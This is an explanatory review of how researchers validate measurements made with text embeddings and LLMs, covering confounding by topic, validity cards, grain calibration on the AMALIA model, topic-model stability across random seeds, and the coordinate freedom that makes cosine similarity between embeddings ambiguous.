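Suppose two numbers represent each letter, the first for attitude and the second for topic. The letters (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have opposite attitudes and the same topic value, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. On attitude alone, it would be −1. Two letters with the same attitude and opposite topic values, (1, 3) and (1, −3), have a similarity of −0.8. Anyone who used the cosine to measure agreement in attitude would get both pairs backwards. In general, if two letters have attitudes of 1 and −1 and share a topic value t, their similarity is (t² − 1)/(t² + 1), which is −1 when t is 0, 0 when t is 1, and about 0.98 when t is 10.

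### Subtracting a neutral version

To reduce such confounding, Li and colleagues propose *counterfactual neutralization*. An LLM rewrites each text to remove the construct while preserving the rest, for example by deleting a paper's claims to novelty but keeping its subject. The researcher then subtracts the score of the neutral version from that of the original:

Ĉ = f(e_obs) − f(e_base)

Here e_obs and e_base are the embeddings of the original and the neutral version, and f is the scoring function. Suppose f adds half the topic value to the attitude. The letter at (1, 3) then scores 2.5, and its neutral version at (0, 3) scores 1.5. The difference, 1, is the correct attitude. The same subtraction gives −1 for the letter at (−1, 3), which is also correct.

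The subtraction works here because f is a sum. With cosine similarity, it removes less of the effect of topic. If f is the similarity to the letter at (1, 3), the letter at (−1, 3) scores 0.8 and its neutral version about 0.949, a difference of −0.149. Raising the topic value of all the letters from 3 to 10, with the attitudes unchanged, shrinks the difference to about a tenth of that, −0.015. The method also relies on the LLM to remove the attitude and nothing else, which researchers have to check. Li and colleagues did not use neutralization in their worked example.

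### Five kinds of evidence

They also recommend that researchers publish a set of "validity cards" with any new measure:

| Card | Question |
|---|---|
| Stability | Does the score survive small changes to the embedding model, prompt or preprocessing? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with an independent measure, such as expert ratings? |
| Discriminant and incremental | How well do topic, length and style predict the score, and does it add anything to them in predicting human labels? |
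| Known groups | Does it separate texts that experts already consider high or low? |
| Predictive | Does it predict outcomes that it should, and not those that it shouldn't? |

Li and colleagues tried the first and third cards on GoEmotions, a set of about 54,000 short comments that people had labeled for emotions. The score was the probability, estimated from an embedding, that a comment expressed gratitude. For the stability card, they varied the embedding model, the method of combining word vectors, and the handling of capitals and punctuation, which gave eight versions of the score. The intraclass correlation on 2,000 comments was 0.85 for a single version and 0.98 for the average of all eight.

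On the third card, length and style explained only 2.5% of the variation in the score, but topic explained 77.6%. The nuisance features alone ranked a comment labelled as grateful above one without the label 96.6% of the time, and adding the score raised this to 98.3%.

The 77.6% is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because the topic features came from word counts, and a count of "thanks" is a sign of gratitude. The top-scoring comments included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!". A good measure will fail this test if the nuisance variables contain the construct, so researchers have to decide carefully what to call a nuisance. The score also mistakenly gave a high value to a comment that sarcastically thanked somebody for being ungrateful. This mistake is more revealing because the comment used the wording of gratitude without expressing any.

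Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose measures of social constructs. They found solid evidence of reliability in 11. One paper established convergent validity, one established predictive validity, and none fully established discriminant validity. These counts depend on judgements about what qualifies as full evidence, and they suggest that future reviews have independent raters code each paper twice.

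### Matching human coders through a correlate

Contrary to a common reply, a score needs further validation even if it agrees with human labels, because people and models can share a mistake. Li and colleagues mention that a toxicity classifier might agree with human raters because both treat African American English as toxic.

Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, collects similar cases from other researchers' experiments. In one, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction.

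Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2019) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often answer correctly just by checking whether the two sentences share most of their words, so the researchers wrote test cases in which this rule gives the wrong answer. The models' accuracy fell below 10%, while people scored 97%. Ordinary test cases would not have shown that the models were relying on shared words.

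Pita proposes *grain calibration*, a method for theoretical constructs. The researcher splits the construct into yes-or-no questions taken from its theory, has the LLM answer each one with a supporting quotation, and combines the answers by an explicit rule. A month later, in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, Pita (2026) applied the method to AMALIA, a 9-billion-parameter model publicly funded by Portugal. The construct was authority, one of the concerns in moral foundations theory. The texts were 748 Reddit comments that trained annotators had coded in English and another LLM had translated into European Portuguese.

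Each model coded the comments in two ways. In one, it received the whole codebook and gave a single answer. In the other, it answered separate questions, four of which decided the code:

- D: Does the text refer to an authority or the social order?
- A₁: Does it take a stance on obedience, deference or order?
- A₂: Does it judge the conduct, fitness or legitimacy of someone in power?
- A₃: Does it take a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values?

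A comment counted as expressing authority if D and either A₁ or A₂ were true, or if A₃ was true. Mentioning a president alone was not enough. Pita used F1 to compare the codes with the human ones. F1 is 1 for perfect agreement and falls with false alarms and misses. The *recovery gap* is the F1 from the single answer minus the F1 from the separate questions.

| Model and instructions | Single answer | Separate questions | Recovery gap |
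|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA, English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

Pita had predicted that AMALIA's gap would be at least 0.10. On the 448 comments that the pilot study hadn't used, the gap was 0.358 with Portuguese instructions (95% confidence interval 0.287 to 0.434). GPT-OSS had almost no gap on the same texts, so the translation is unlikely to be the cause.

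AMALIA's errors suggest that it was often responding to surface features of the comments. It found authority in 46 comments in which the human coders had unanimously found none. Another LLM, Claude Fable 5, read these under two opposed sets of instructions and settled the disagreements in a third pass. It attributed 36 of the 46 codes to surface features, most often moral outrage about something else or the mere presence of an authority figure. The first two readings agreed on only 63% of the texts, and Pita calls this analysis exploratory.

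Pita concludes that the theory accounts for only about half of AMALIA's performance. But the gap could also arise because AMALIA is bad at answering the separate questions. It answered yes to D for only 17.9% of the 448 comments, although human coders had found authority in half of the full set. A model that can't answer D reliably will have a large gap whether or not its single answers rely on shortcuts.

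AMALIA's agreement with the human coders is also close to what a program would get by answering yes every time. By Pita's counts, 374 of the 748 comments were positive, so such a program would have an F1 of 0.667. AMALIA scored slightly above that with Portuguese instructions and slightly below it with English ones. The study is good evidence that AMALIA shouldn't be used to measure authority, but weaker evidence that a model can match human coders closely for the wrong reasons.

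A thermometer also relies on a correlate, the expansion of mercury. Its readings are trustworthy because the link between heat and expansion holds wherever people use the thermometer. A model that detects authority through moral outrage is unreliable because one often occurs without the other. McCoy's approach tests for this directly by finding cases where the correlate and the construct diverge.

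### Embeddings designed for measurement

One could also choose embeddings that make rival explanations easier to detect. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, argues that developers mostly judge embeddings by how well they support prediction and search, which doesn't make them good scientific instruments. He proposes four criteria, each with a possible test:

| Criterion | Possible test |
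|---|---|
| Distances and directions behave in stable, interpretable ways | Similarities stay the same when one trains on different parts of a corpus |
| Researchers can trace a direction back to words | People who see only the words nearest to a direction agree on what it represents |
| The embedding responds to meaning more than to surface form | Rewordings with the same meaning are closer than similar strings with different meanings |
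| The structure resembles human concepts | Similarities match people's judgements of typicality best at the level of "chair", not "furniture" or "kitchen chair" |

Plisiecki finds *static* embeddings a better default than *contextual* ones by these criteria. A static embedding gives a word one fixed vector, while a contextual embedding gives it a different vector in each text. With static embeddings, a researcher can define a direction from a list of words and inspect the words nearest to it. Capital letters, punctuation and position in the sentence have little influence. Contextual embeddings mix meaning with grammar and surface cues in proportions that vary by layer, so the researcher must also justify the choice of layer. Word frequency and punctuation can distort the distances between them, and results can be unstable in the small samples common in psychology.

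He acknowledges that static embeddings have limits. The vector for "bank" averages the word's river and finance senses, and a word's nearest neighbours can change with the training method, especially in languages where words take many forms. In the long term, he proposes reshaping contextual embeddings and building dictionaries of interpretable reference points for them, rather than abandoning them.

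The case for static embeddings is strongest for studying what words mean across a whole corpus and weaker for individual letters. Averaging the static vectors of the words gives "I'm worried, not angry" and "I'm angry, not worried" the same embedding. Static vectors also do not remove the influence of topic, since a letter about hospitals still contains hospital words. Plisiecki's criteria make an instrument easier to inspect, and inspecting it may reveal that it measures the wrong thing.

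### Can a network refute a bad measure?

Critics object that a network of expected relations is too loose to refute anything. Suppose the letters that an LLM rates as most worried come from people who never attend the hearing. The ratings may be wrong, but a defender can reply that worried people stay at home, or that the hearing was at a bad time. Cronbach and Meehl themselves say that a failed prediction may be the fault of the test, the theory or the study. They also concede that an incomplete network leaves a construct's meaning "disturbingly loose".

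Borsboom's version of the objection, as Freiesleben reports it, is that a network can unambiguously identify few, if any, of psychology's theoretical terms. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have used networks to quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

Cronbach and Meehl reply that the network must be explicit enough for others to reject it, and that anyone who revises it after a failure must test the revision on new data. If other evidence strongly supports the rest of the network, a failed prediction counts against the test. People who only want to use a test should wait until its predictions hold. Freiesleben adds that psychologists' networks may be thin because it is hard to test the same people on many things, whereas running one more benchmark on an LLM is easy. Scoring the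 same letters for twenty constructs is equally easy, but all twenty scores would come from one method, and using an independent method would still take time and money.

The reply is most convincing when a rival explanation is specific. If an LLM's worry ratings actually track length, adding neutral sentences to a letter should raise its rating. Researchers can test this without any theory of worry, and if the rating rises, no account of who attends hearings will explain the increase. Such experiments can rule out only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of, which is why Cronbach and Meehl held that researchers can adopt a construct but never prove it correct.

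## The view that a text model's reading is an interpretation

Researchers who test a score against rival explanations assume that it has a correct value, as a thermometer's reading does. On the fifth view, much of what researchers want to learn from texts has no correct value, because a text means something only to a reader.

Suppose a letter to the council ends, "I trust you will give this matter the attention it deserves." A newcomer may find this polite, while an official who has opened hundreds of such letters may find it threatening. Both know English and neither has overlooked a word, so their disagreement is no reason to think either has made a mistake.

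Stine and Deitrick take this idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who defined a sign as "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". An interpretation therefore depends on the respect considered as well as on who is interpreting. For example, a harsh review of a jazz album is close to a glowing review of another jazz album when compared by genre, but closer to a harsh review of a metal album when compared by tone.

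Temperature readings also depend on a choice of scale, but converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two temperature differences is larger. Comparing reviews by tone instead of genre does change which ones are closest together, and no formula recovers one arrangement from the other. The reviews therefore have no single geometry for an instrument to preserve.

A better reply is that there is a fact to measure once researchers specify whose reading they mean and which quality of the text they are asking about. For example, a survey of council officials could find how threatening the letter's last line sounds to them on average. This reply seems right, and it means that the fifth view doesn't rule out measuring meaning. But it requires researchers to say whose reading they are measuring and to ask whether a text model's readings match those people's.

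### How much room a text leaves for interpretation

Some texts leave less room for interpretation than others. In *Semiotic Complexity and Its Epistemological Implications for Modeling Culture*, Stine and Deitrick (2025) use the term *semiotic complexity* for how much a sign's meaning can vary with the reader. Translating "hello" into Mandarin needs little justification, but translating the *Zhuangzi*, a classical Chinese philosophical text, into English requires many interpretive choices. Other translators can assess those choices only if the translator explains the theory behind them.

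Two models that look alike can differ in the same way. One classifier sorts texts into English and Mandarin, another into religious and not religious, and a researcher would normally check both by their accuracy on new texts. But scholars define religion in several reasonable ways that conflict. If the people who labelled the training examples counted prayers to a deity as religious, but not a sports fan's rituals before a match, the classifier's output will reflect a theory that religion involves gods, whatever the researcher believes.

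Accuracy may barely reflect the problem. A classifier might reproduce every label on 1,000 test texts, including 20 that describe rituals without gods and are labeled not religious. A researcher who counts such rituals as religious would disagree with it on those 20 and still find it 98% accurate. If the study is about secular ritual, those 20 may be the only texts that matter. Stine and Deitrick argue that the researcher can see such an error only after stating a theory of religion.

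### Symbols, representation and distance

In *The Differential Meaning of Models*, Stine and Deitrick set out what determines the structure that a model gives to a set of texts. A researcher has to choose

- a set of symbols S, such as documents or words;
- a representation R of those symbols, such as a table of word counts;
- a measure d of the distance between any two of them.

The structure is the collection of all the distances:

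f(S | R, d) = { d(R[sᵢ], R[sⱼ]) : sᵢ, sⱼ ∈ S, i ≠ j }

Here R[sᵢ] is the representation of symbol sᵢ. All three choices are needed to determine the structure. For example, three documents might have "hot" and "cold" counts of A = (2, 1), B = (4, 2) and C = (1, 2).

| Pair | Cosine distance | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 2.24 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 1.41 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 3 |

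A is closest to B by cosine distance, because they have the same mix of words, but closest to C by straight-line distance, because B is longer. Both columns use the same documents and counts. Stine and Deitrick compare a representation to exposed film, which a photographer can develop into different pictures.

The representation results from many choices. To make a table of word counts, someone may lowercase the words, split the text into tokens and drop very common words. Stine and Deitrick write θ for the whole sequence of steps, including any training, so the structure becomes f(S | θR, d). An LLM's layers can be part of θ, just as counting can.

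They then apply the same idea to the models. If two versions of θ give the same documents different structures, one can measure how far apart those structures are. Doing this for many versions gives a geometry in which each point is a model, so researchers can compare models without understanding how they work inside. They call a choice "meaningless" if it never changes the structure. A researcher may want to find settings at which the random seed, the number that determines a model's random starting point, is meaningless.

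Stine and Deitrick call a model's characteristic way of structuring signs its interpretive disposition, and attribute it partly to the model's training goal. Unlike people, who have varied goals and can change them, a model is given its goal from outside. It also has to fit a single structure to texts by many writers who used words for different purposes. They therefore recommend using several models that are each coherent but conflict with one another when a subject has high semiotic complexity.

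This view is in some tension with the thermometer condition. Stine and Deitrick credit Mallory with the principle that instruments are useful insofar as their internal states accurately reflect the states of their surroundings. Yet they also hold that a text model partly constructs what it measures and can't neutrally extract a state from a text. The principle can still apply if the state is how certain people read the text, but then somebody has to find out how those people read it.

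### Ninety models of the same album reviews

Stine and Deitrick tried the framework on 24,378 album reviews from Pitchfork, using latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a kind of *topic model*. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. One topic might favour "guitar" and "riff", and another "beat" and "rapper".

They trained 90 models on the full collection, ten for each of nine topic counts from 5 to 1,000. Models with the same number of topics differed only in their random seeds. They used each model to represent the same 1,000 reviews by their topic proportions. They measured the distance between two reviews with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the reviews have the same mixture of topics and largest when they have no topics in common. This gave a 1,000 by 1,000 table of distances for each model.

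To compare two tables, they used *Procrustes distance*, named after a figure in Greek myth who stretched or trimmed his guests to fit a bed. It measures the misfit that remains after one has made two arrangements of the same points match as well as possible. In the usual version, which is consistent with the figures they report, the steps are as follows:

1. Shift each arrangement so that its average point is at zero.
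2. Rescale each so that its points' squared distances from zero add up to 1.
3. Rotate, reflect and resize one arrangement to bring its points as close as possible to their counterparts in the other.
4. Add up the squared distances that remain.

The result is 0 if the arrangements have the same shape and 1 if no amount of turning and resizing brings them closer together. When each reading is a single number, the result equals 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two sets of readings. The distance between Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers is therefore 0. If an accurate thermometer shows 0, 10 and 15 °C and another shows the squares of those numbers, 0, 100 and 225, the distance between them is 0.063. In the experiment, each point is a review, and its coordinates are the 1,000 distances in its row.

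For comparison, Stine and Deitrick included structures with random distances and a structure in which all reviews are equally far apart. These are the mean Procrustes distances:

| Topics | Between two seeds (standard deviation) | To random structures | To equal distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.333 (0.096) | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 15 | 0.271 (0.037) | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| 30 | 0.277 (0.024) | 0.992 | 0.989 |
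| 50 | 0.277 (0.024) | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| 100 | 0.259 (0.024) | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| 200 | 0.249 (0.016) | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| 500 | 0.321 (0.021) | 0.960 | 0.934 |
| 750 | 0.320 (0.023) | 0.944 | 0.907 |
| 1,000 | 0.314 (0.016) | 0.923 | 0.880 |

Changing only the seed clearly affects the structure a model finds. If the distance used is the version described above, about a quarter of the variation in one model's structure has no match in another's even at 200 topics, the best case. But the models are much closer to one another than to random structures, so most of what a model finds doesn't depend on its seed. The seed matters most with 5 topics, although the difference between 5 and 500 topics is too small to mean much with only ten models of each.

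Changing the number of topics sometimes matters hardly more than changing the seed. The average distance between models with 100 topics and models with 200 is 0.27, compared with 0.26 and 0.25 within the two groups. Using Procrustes distance probably made little difference either. Across all 4,005 pairs of models, it correlated at −0.99 with an ordinary correlation between the tables. The sign is negative because the ordinary correlation measures similarity instead of distance.

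A low distance between seeds isn't always a good sign. The table's last column falls as the number of topics grows, so the structures are moving towards one in which every review is equally far from every other. A method that reached that structure would give the same result with every seed and would distinguish nothing. The models in this experiment are still far from this.

### Is a different seed a different perspective?

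Stine and Deitrick leave open whether to treat differences between seeds as a nuisance and look for settings that reduce them, or to keep many models because the variation may contain information about the reviews. The experiment doesn't give enough support for the second option, since a random seed has no goals or background that would make its effect an interpretation.

Running more seeds would help show whether the differences between models are noise. They would look like noise if the structures from a thousand seeds scattered evenly around one average, and averaging would then remove them. If the structures fell into a few distinct groups, each group might correspond to a way of reading the reviews, and researchers could check whether any listeners sort albums that way. The large spread at 5 topics is compatible with such groups, but ten models are too few to show that they exist.

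The experiment involved no readers, so it can't show whether any of the 90 structures captures what the reviews mean to anyone. Stine and Deitrick intended it only as a demonstration and left interpretation for later work. The experiment also tested only one fairly old kind of model. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) describes how researchers now use LLMs to turn cultural material into variables, sometimes from instructions alone. With LLMs, θ also includes the wording of the instructions, and changing that wording could have a larger or smaller effect than changing the seed.

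### What an LLM represents

Calling a model's reading an interpretation raises the question of what it interprets. The philosopher Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that LLMs represent a class of appropriate text, which their makers have constructed, and don't directly represent the world.

Ruyant uses maps to argue that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents. The model's makers, institutions or settled practice can establish these norms. A map of Lisbon with a street in the wrong place misrepresents Lisbon, which is a problem for accounts on which a model represents whatever it resembles. Someone who uses an accurate map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing it, because it isn't a map of Brussels. This is a problem for accounts on which a model represents whatever its user intends.

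The makers of an LLM influence what counts as appropriate text at several stages. They may remove documents that contain blacklisted words, and rate the rest by how similar it is to trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Later they train the model to produce answers that human raters would like. When an LLM continues "Venus is a" with "planet", Ruyant takes the output to stand for an English word that would suitably come next, not for a kind of astronomical object. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a fiction in which the user imagines how such a conversation would go.

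By the same reasoning, when an LLM gives a letter 4 out of 5 for worry, the 4 represents a suitable reply to the request. Taking it as a fact about the letter's writer requires a further inference.

Ruyant's reasons for denying that LLMs represent the world directly vary in strength. One is that many tokens are only pieces of words. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", which don't stand for parts of anything in the world. The letters of a written word don't either, yet the word can still refer to something. Another reason is that LLMs learn from texts, not from data about the world itself. Ruyant accepts that people can learn about the world indirectly from an LLM, because language reflects some aspects of the world.

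Measurement can be indirect, as it is with a mercury thermometer. Ruyant's account is therefore compatible with using an LLM to measure worry, but it explains why the inference needs separate evidence. His theory also allows practice to establish new norms, so if researchers validated an LLM for rating worry and agreed on how to use it, its ratings could come to represent worry.

Ruyant leaves aside models that also process images and speech. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some LLMs now receive images and audio, and that an LLM acting as an agent can find out whether its code fails when run. This weakens the premise that LLMs have only text to learn from. However, the feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers train it further on records of such episodes. Nobody seems to have tested whether acting in this way changes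 a model's internal representations.

### Instruments that already contain what they measure

In *Language Models as Measurement Apparatus for Culture*, Chang (2026) treats the model, the data, the human annotation and the evaluation as parts of one apparatus, and argues that this apparatus helps constitute the cultural reality it measures. Chang draws on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad's idea of an *agential cut*, a boundary between the phenomenon and the instrument that could have been drawn elsewhere. Chang holds that design choices determine this boundary, and illustrates this with three case studies of television and film dialogue.

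Ordinary instruments can also disturb what they measure. If a thermometer at 20 °C goes into a cup of water at 80 °C, and its heat capacity is a hundredth of the water's, both end up at about 79.4 °C. Anyone who knows the two heat capacities can correct for this. Chang identifies a harder problem with language models, which have already absorbed much of the culture that researchers use them to study. Suppose someone measures how unusual a line of film dialogue is by how improbable it is under a model. A line that astonished its first audience may be highly probable under a model whose training data includes thousands of quotations of it. Correcting for this would require knowing what was in the training data and how strongly each text affected the model.

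The claim that an apparatus helps to constitute culture could mean more than one thing. Deciding what counts as an unusual line helps determine what the scores are about. But scoring an old film doesn't change what the actors said in it. Scores could change later films if studios used them to choose scripts, and researchers could investigate that effect like any other.

### Can an interpretation be wrong?

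The obvious objection is that if every reading is an interpretation, nobody can call a reading wrong. Some writers come close to accepting this for cultural material. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues that when people use language models for cultural production, the models have no clear reference point to deviate from, so "bias" is the wrong word. The paper recommends asking what position the model's output reflects.

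But a reading can fail even if there is no universal reference point. For example, a new seed may move a review from one cluster to another although the text and the intended reader are the same. A claim about which cluster the review belongs to then reflects the seed as well as the review. One can detect this failure of measurement stability without knowing the right answer.

A stable reading may also be unfit for its stated purpose. The religion classifier is a poor instrument for studying secular ritual, however accurately it reproduces its labels. This reply works only if researchers state the purpose before they see the results. If they choose a theory of religion afterwards to fit the results, they can make almost any classifier seem suitable.

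Some cultural questions have answers that can be checked outside the model. If a model gets the relations among currencies wrong, for example, its reading is a mistake rather than another perspective. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* describes a study that tested eight models against real patterns of similarity among 170 countries in nine domains, including food, religion, language and currency. Newer models trained to follow instructions matched these patterns better than older ones, but larger models weren't reliably better. How closely a model matched the patterns also helped predict how well it could assist someone from an unfamiliar culture, for example by recommending a recipe.

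Success on such questions doesn't show that a model reads texts as people in those countries do. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 cultural benchmarks and objected that many benchmarks treat culture as static facts or uniform values. Anthropologists see culture as changing and as something people enact in particular situations. *Computational hermeneutics* (2026) recommends evaluations that include people, measure the cultural context as well as the model's output, and continue over time.

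For the letter to the council, this could mean asking officials how threatening they find its last line, and asking again when new officials take over. If they find the line threatening and an LLM rates it friendly, the LLM's rating is wrong about how officials read it, even if the newcomer also finds it friendly.

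## Which distances inside a model are fixed by what it does

Officials can dispute an LLM's rating of a letter because the rating is part of its output. Many studies instead use distances between a model's internal vectors, and some changes to these vectors don't alter any prediction. If a model could make the same predictions whether Oslo's vector was close to Cairo's or far from it, its behavior doesn't depend on that distance, and a researcher needs another reason to think the distance tracks anything.

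Temperature scales have a mild version of this problem, since converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but preserves comparisons of differences. To find out which comparisons of vectors are preserved, we have to know which changes don't affect a model's predictions.

### The same predictions with a different cosine

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked this out for a simple kind of recommendation model. The model assigns a vector to every user and every item, such as a film, and uses the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector to predict how much the user will like the item. An LLM's last step has the same form, with the text so far in place of the user and a possible next token in place of the item.

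Take a user at (3, 2) and two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1). Now double the first coordinate of every film and halve the first coordinate of every user:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User | (3, 2) | (1.5, 2) |
| Film 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Film 2 | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Prediction for film 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Prediction for film 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Cosine similarity of the films | 0 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

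The doubling and halving cancel in every dot product, so no prediction changes, but two films whose vectors were at right angles now look fairly similar. With a factor d in place of 2, their similarity is (d² − 1)/(d² + 1), which can be made arbitrarily close to −1 or 1 by the choice of d. The same formula gave the similarity of two letters with opposite attitudes and a shared topic, but the squared number there was a fact about the letters, whereas d is arbitrary.

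In general, let X be a table of which users chose which films. The model learns two tables of weights, A and B, so that XABᵀ approximates X. The rows of XA are the users' vectors and the rows of B are the films' vectors. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal,

(XAD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = XADD⁻¹Bᵀ = XABᵀ.

This is an example of *coordinate freedom*. Whether training leaves D free depends on the penalty that developers add to discourage large weights. Steck and colleagues compare two training objectives, in which λ sets the strength of the penalty:

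| Quantity to minimise | Is D free? |
|---|---|
| ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖² | Yes |
| ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²) | No |

If the penalty applies to the product ABᵀ, every D does equally well, because A and B never appear separately. In linear models, this penalty is equivalent to randomly dropping some of the inputs during training. If the penalty applies to users and films separately, much as weight decay does in neural networks, D changes the size of the penalty. In the example, the squares of all the coordinates add up to 17 before the change and 16.25 after it. With this penalty, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which preserve every angle.

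When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are films, one permissible D makes the similarity between any two different films exactly 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five clusters, and three reasonable rescalings of one solution gave very different similarities between items. The researchers expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but they proved their results only for linear models.

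A trained model's vectors are definite numbers, so everyone who computes the cosine between two of them will get the same value. But the model's predictions give no reason to prefer that value to another.

### Does training with unit vectors help?

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the derivation but attributes the problem to training rather than to cosine similarity. Developers who want to use cosines should keep every vector at length 1 during training, as Bouhsine says sentence-transformers, a family of text-embedding models, do. Rescaling the vectors afterwards doesn't help, because it leaves their cosines unchanged. For example, (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.6 both before and after rescaling. With unit vectors, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so both give the same nearest neighbours.

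Bouhsine tries to prove that any rescaling would change the length of some vector from 1. The proof has a gap, because stretching one coordinate can make up for shrinking another. For example, suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. We can multiply their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second coordinates by √0.5, and divide the users' coordinates by the same numbers. Both films still have length 1 and every prediction is the same, but the similarity between the films rises from 0 to 0.5.

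A third film at (1, 0) would prevent this, because its length would grow to about 1.22. In general, ruling out every linear change except rotations takes at least k(k + 1)/2 vectors with k coordinates, pointing in sufficiently varied directions. For 768 coordinates, a common size for text embeddings, that is 295,296 vectors. Developers often train on more texts than that, so the conclusion probably holds for many embedding models even though the proof fails.

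A well-defined cosine can still be meaningless. Suppose someone pairs letters at random and trains a model to give the letters in each pair similar unit vectors. The training data may determine every cosine, but the cosines will reflect the random pairing rather than the letters' content. Bouhsine claims that a distance is meaningful if and only if the training objective excludes the changes of coordinates that would alter it. This example shows that the condition is not sufficient. Steck and colleagues are more careful, leaving open whether the objective that gives unique cosines also gives the best measure of similarity in meaning.

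The likely meaning of the cosine similarity between two texts depends on what the model's training rewarded. Training a model to place paraphrases close together gives us reason to expect high similarity between texts with the same meaning, but less reason to expect low similarity between letters that take opposite sides on the same topic.

### Stretching a hidden layer

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the problem to the hidden layers of neural networks. Suppose that a layer produces a vector h and the next step multiplies it by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix D,

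(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh,

so one can replace h by Dh, correct the next step's weights, and leave the output as it was. D no longer has to be diagonal, so it can stretch the vectors in any direction and mix their coordinates. Cain calls this gauge freedom, a term from physics.

To see how much it matters, Cain inserted such changes into two small trained networks that classify images. Every predicted label stayed the same:

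| Network | Mean change in cosine similarity | Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.133 | 0.721 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 0.050 | 0.723 |

The overlap is the number of neighbours that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. Cain describes an overlap of 0.72 as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, but two lists of ten that share 8.4 members already have that overlap, so the change is closer to 16%. Stronger distortions changed more neighbours. When D stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, about 37% of the photographs got a new nearest neighbour.

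Cain recommends using quantities that no such change affects, or else declaring a standard choice of coordinates. One such choice is *whitening*, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening makes results comparable, but it is a convention, like putting zero at the freezing point of water. It can also magnify noise. In the digits network, the variance ranged from about 0.015 in one direction to 36.6 in another, so whitening stretches the first direction about 49 times as much as the second. If the first contains mostly noise, whitened distances will be much noisier than the original ones.

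Cain acknowledges that large LLMs may allow less freedom. Many of their layers add to a shared set of activations, and the normalisation steps between layers depend on the lengths of the activation vectors. A stretch would change those lengths, so adjusting the weights that follow wouldn't undo it unless the normalisation were changed too.

### How much freedom identical predictions leave

Linear changes are enough to alter cosines, but one might worry that bending or scrambling the vectors could also leave the predictions alone. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem that excludes this for the last layer. It covers models that compute the probability of token y after text x as

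p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where f(x) is the text's vector, g(y) is the token's vector, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. The theorem also requires diversity, which means that the differences among the text vectors, and among the token vectors, span every direction of the space. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and vectors of around a thousand coordinates, so the requirement is easy to meet. If two such models give every token the same probability after every text, then f(x) = Af′(x) for some invertible matrix A, with a matching change to the token vectors.

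The theorem separates readings that the predictions determine from readings that they leave open:

| Reading from the last layer | After a rotation | After any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a linear probe can recover latitude exactly | Same | Same |
| Whether two steps, such as France to Paris and Poland to Warsaw, are equal | Same | Same |
| Whether one vector is midway between two others | Same | Same |
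| Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours | Same | Can change |
| The value of one coordinate | Can change | Can change |

For instance, a probe that multiplies h by weights w gives the same reading as one that multiplies Ah by suitably corrected weights, though a penalty on large weights would break this equivalence because the corrected weights may be larger. The evidence that one vector takes many countries to their capitals also doesn't depend on angles, which may be part of why such experiments work.

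All this assumes identical predictions. Two separately trained models will at best make nearly identical ones, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that the distances inside two such models can still be very different. In a small version of their construction, a model has to name the city that a text is about, and it places texts about Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Cairo at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A second model is the same except that Berlin and Rome have swapped places. In both models, each city's token vector has length ρ and points in the same direction as the texts about that city.

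| ρ | Probability of the right city | KL divergence between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 |

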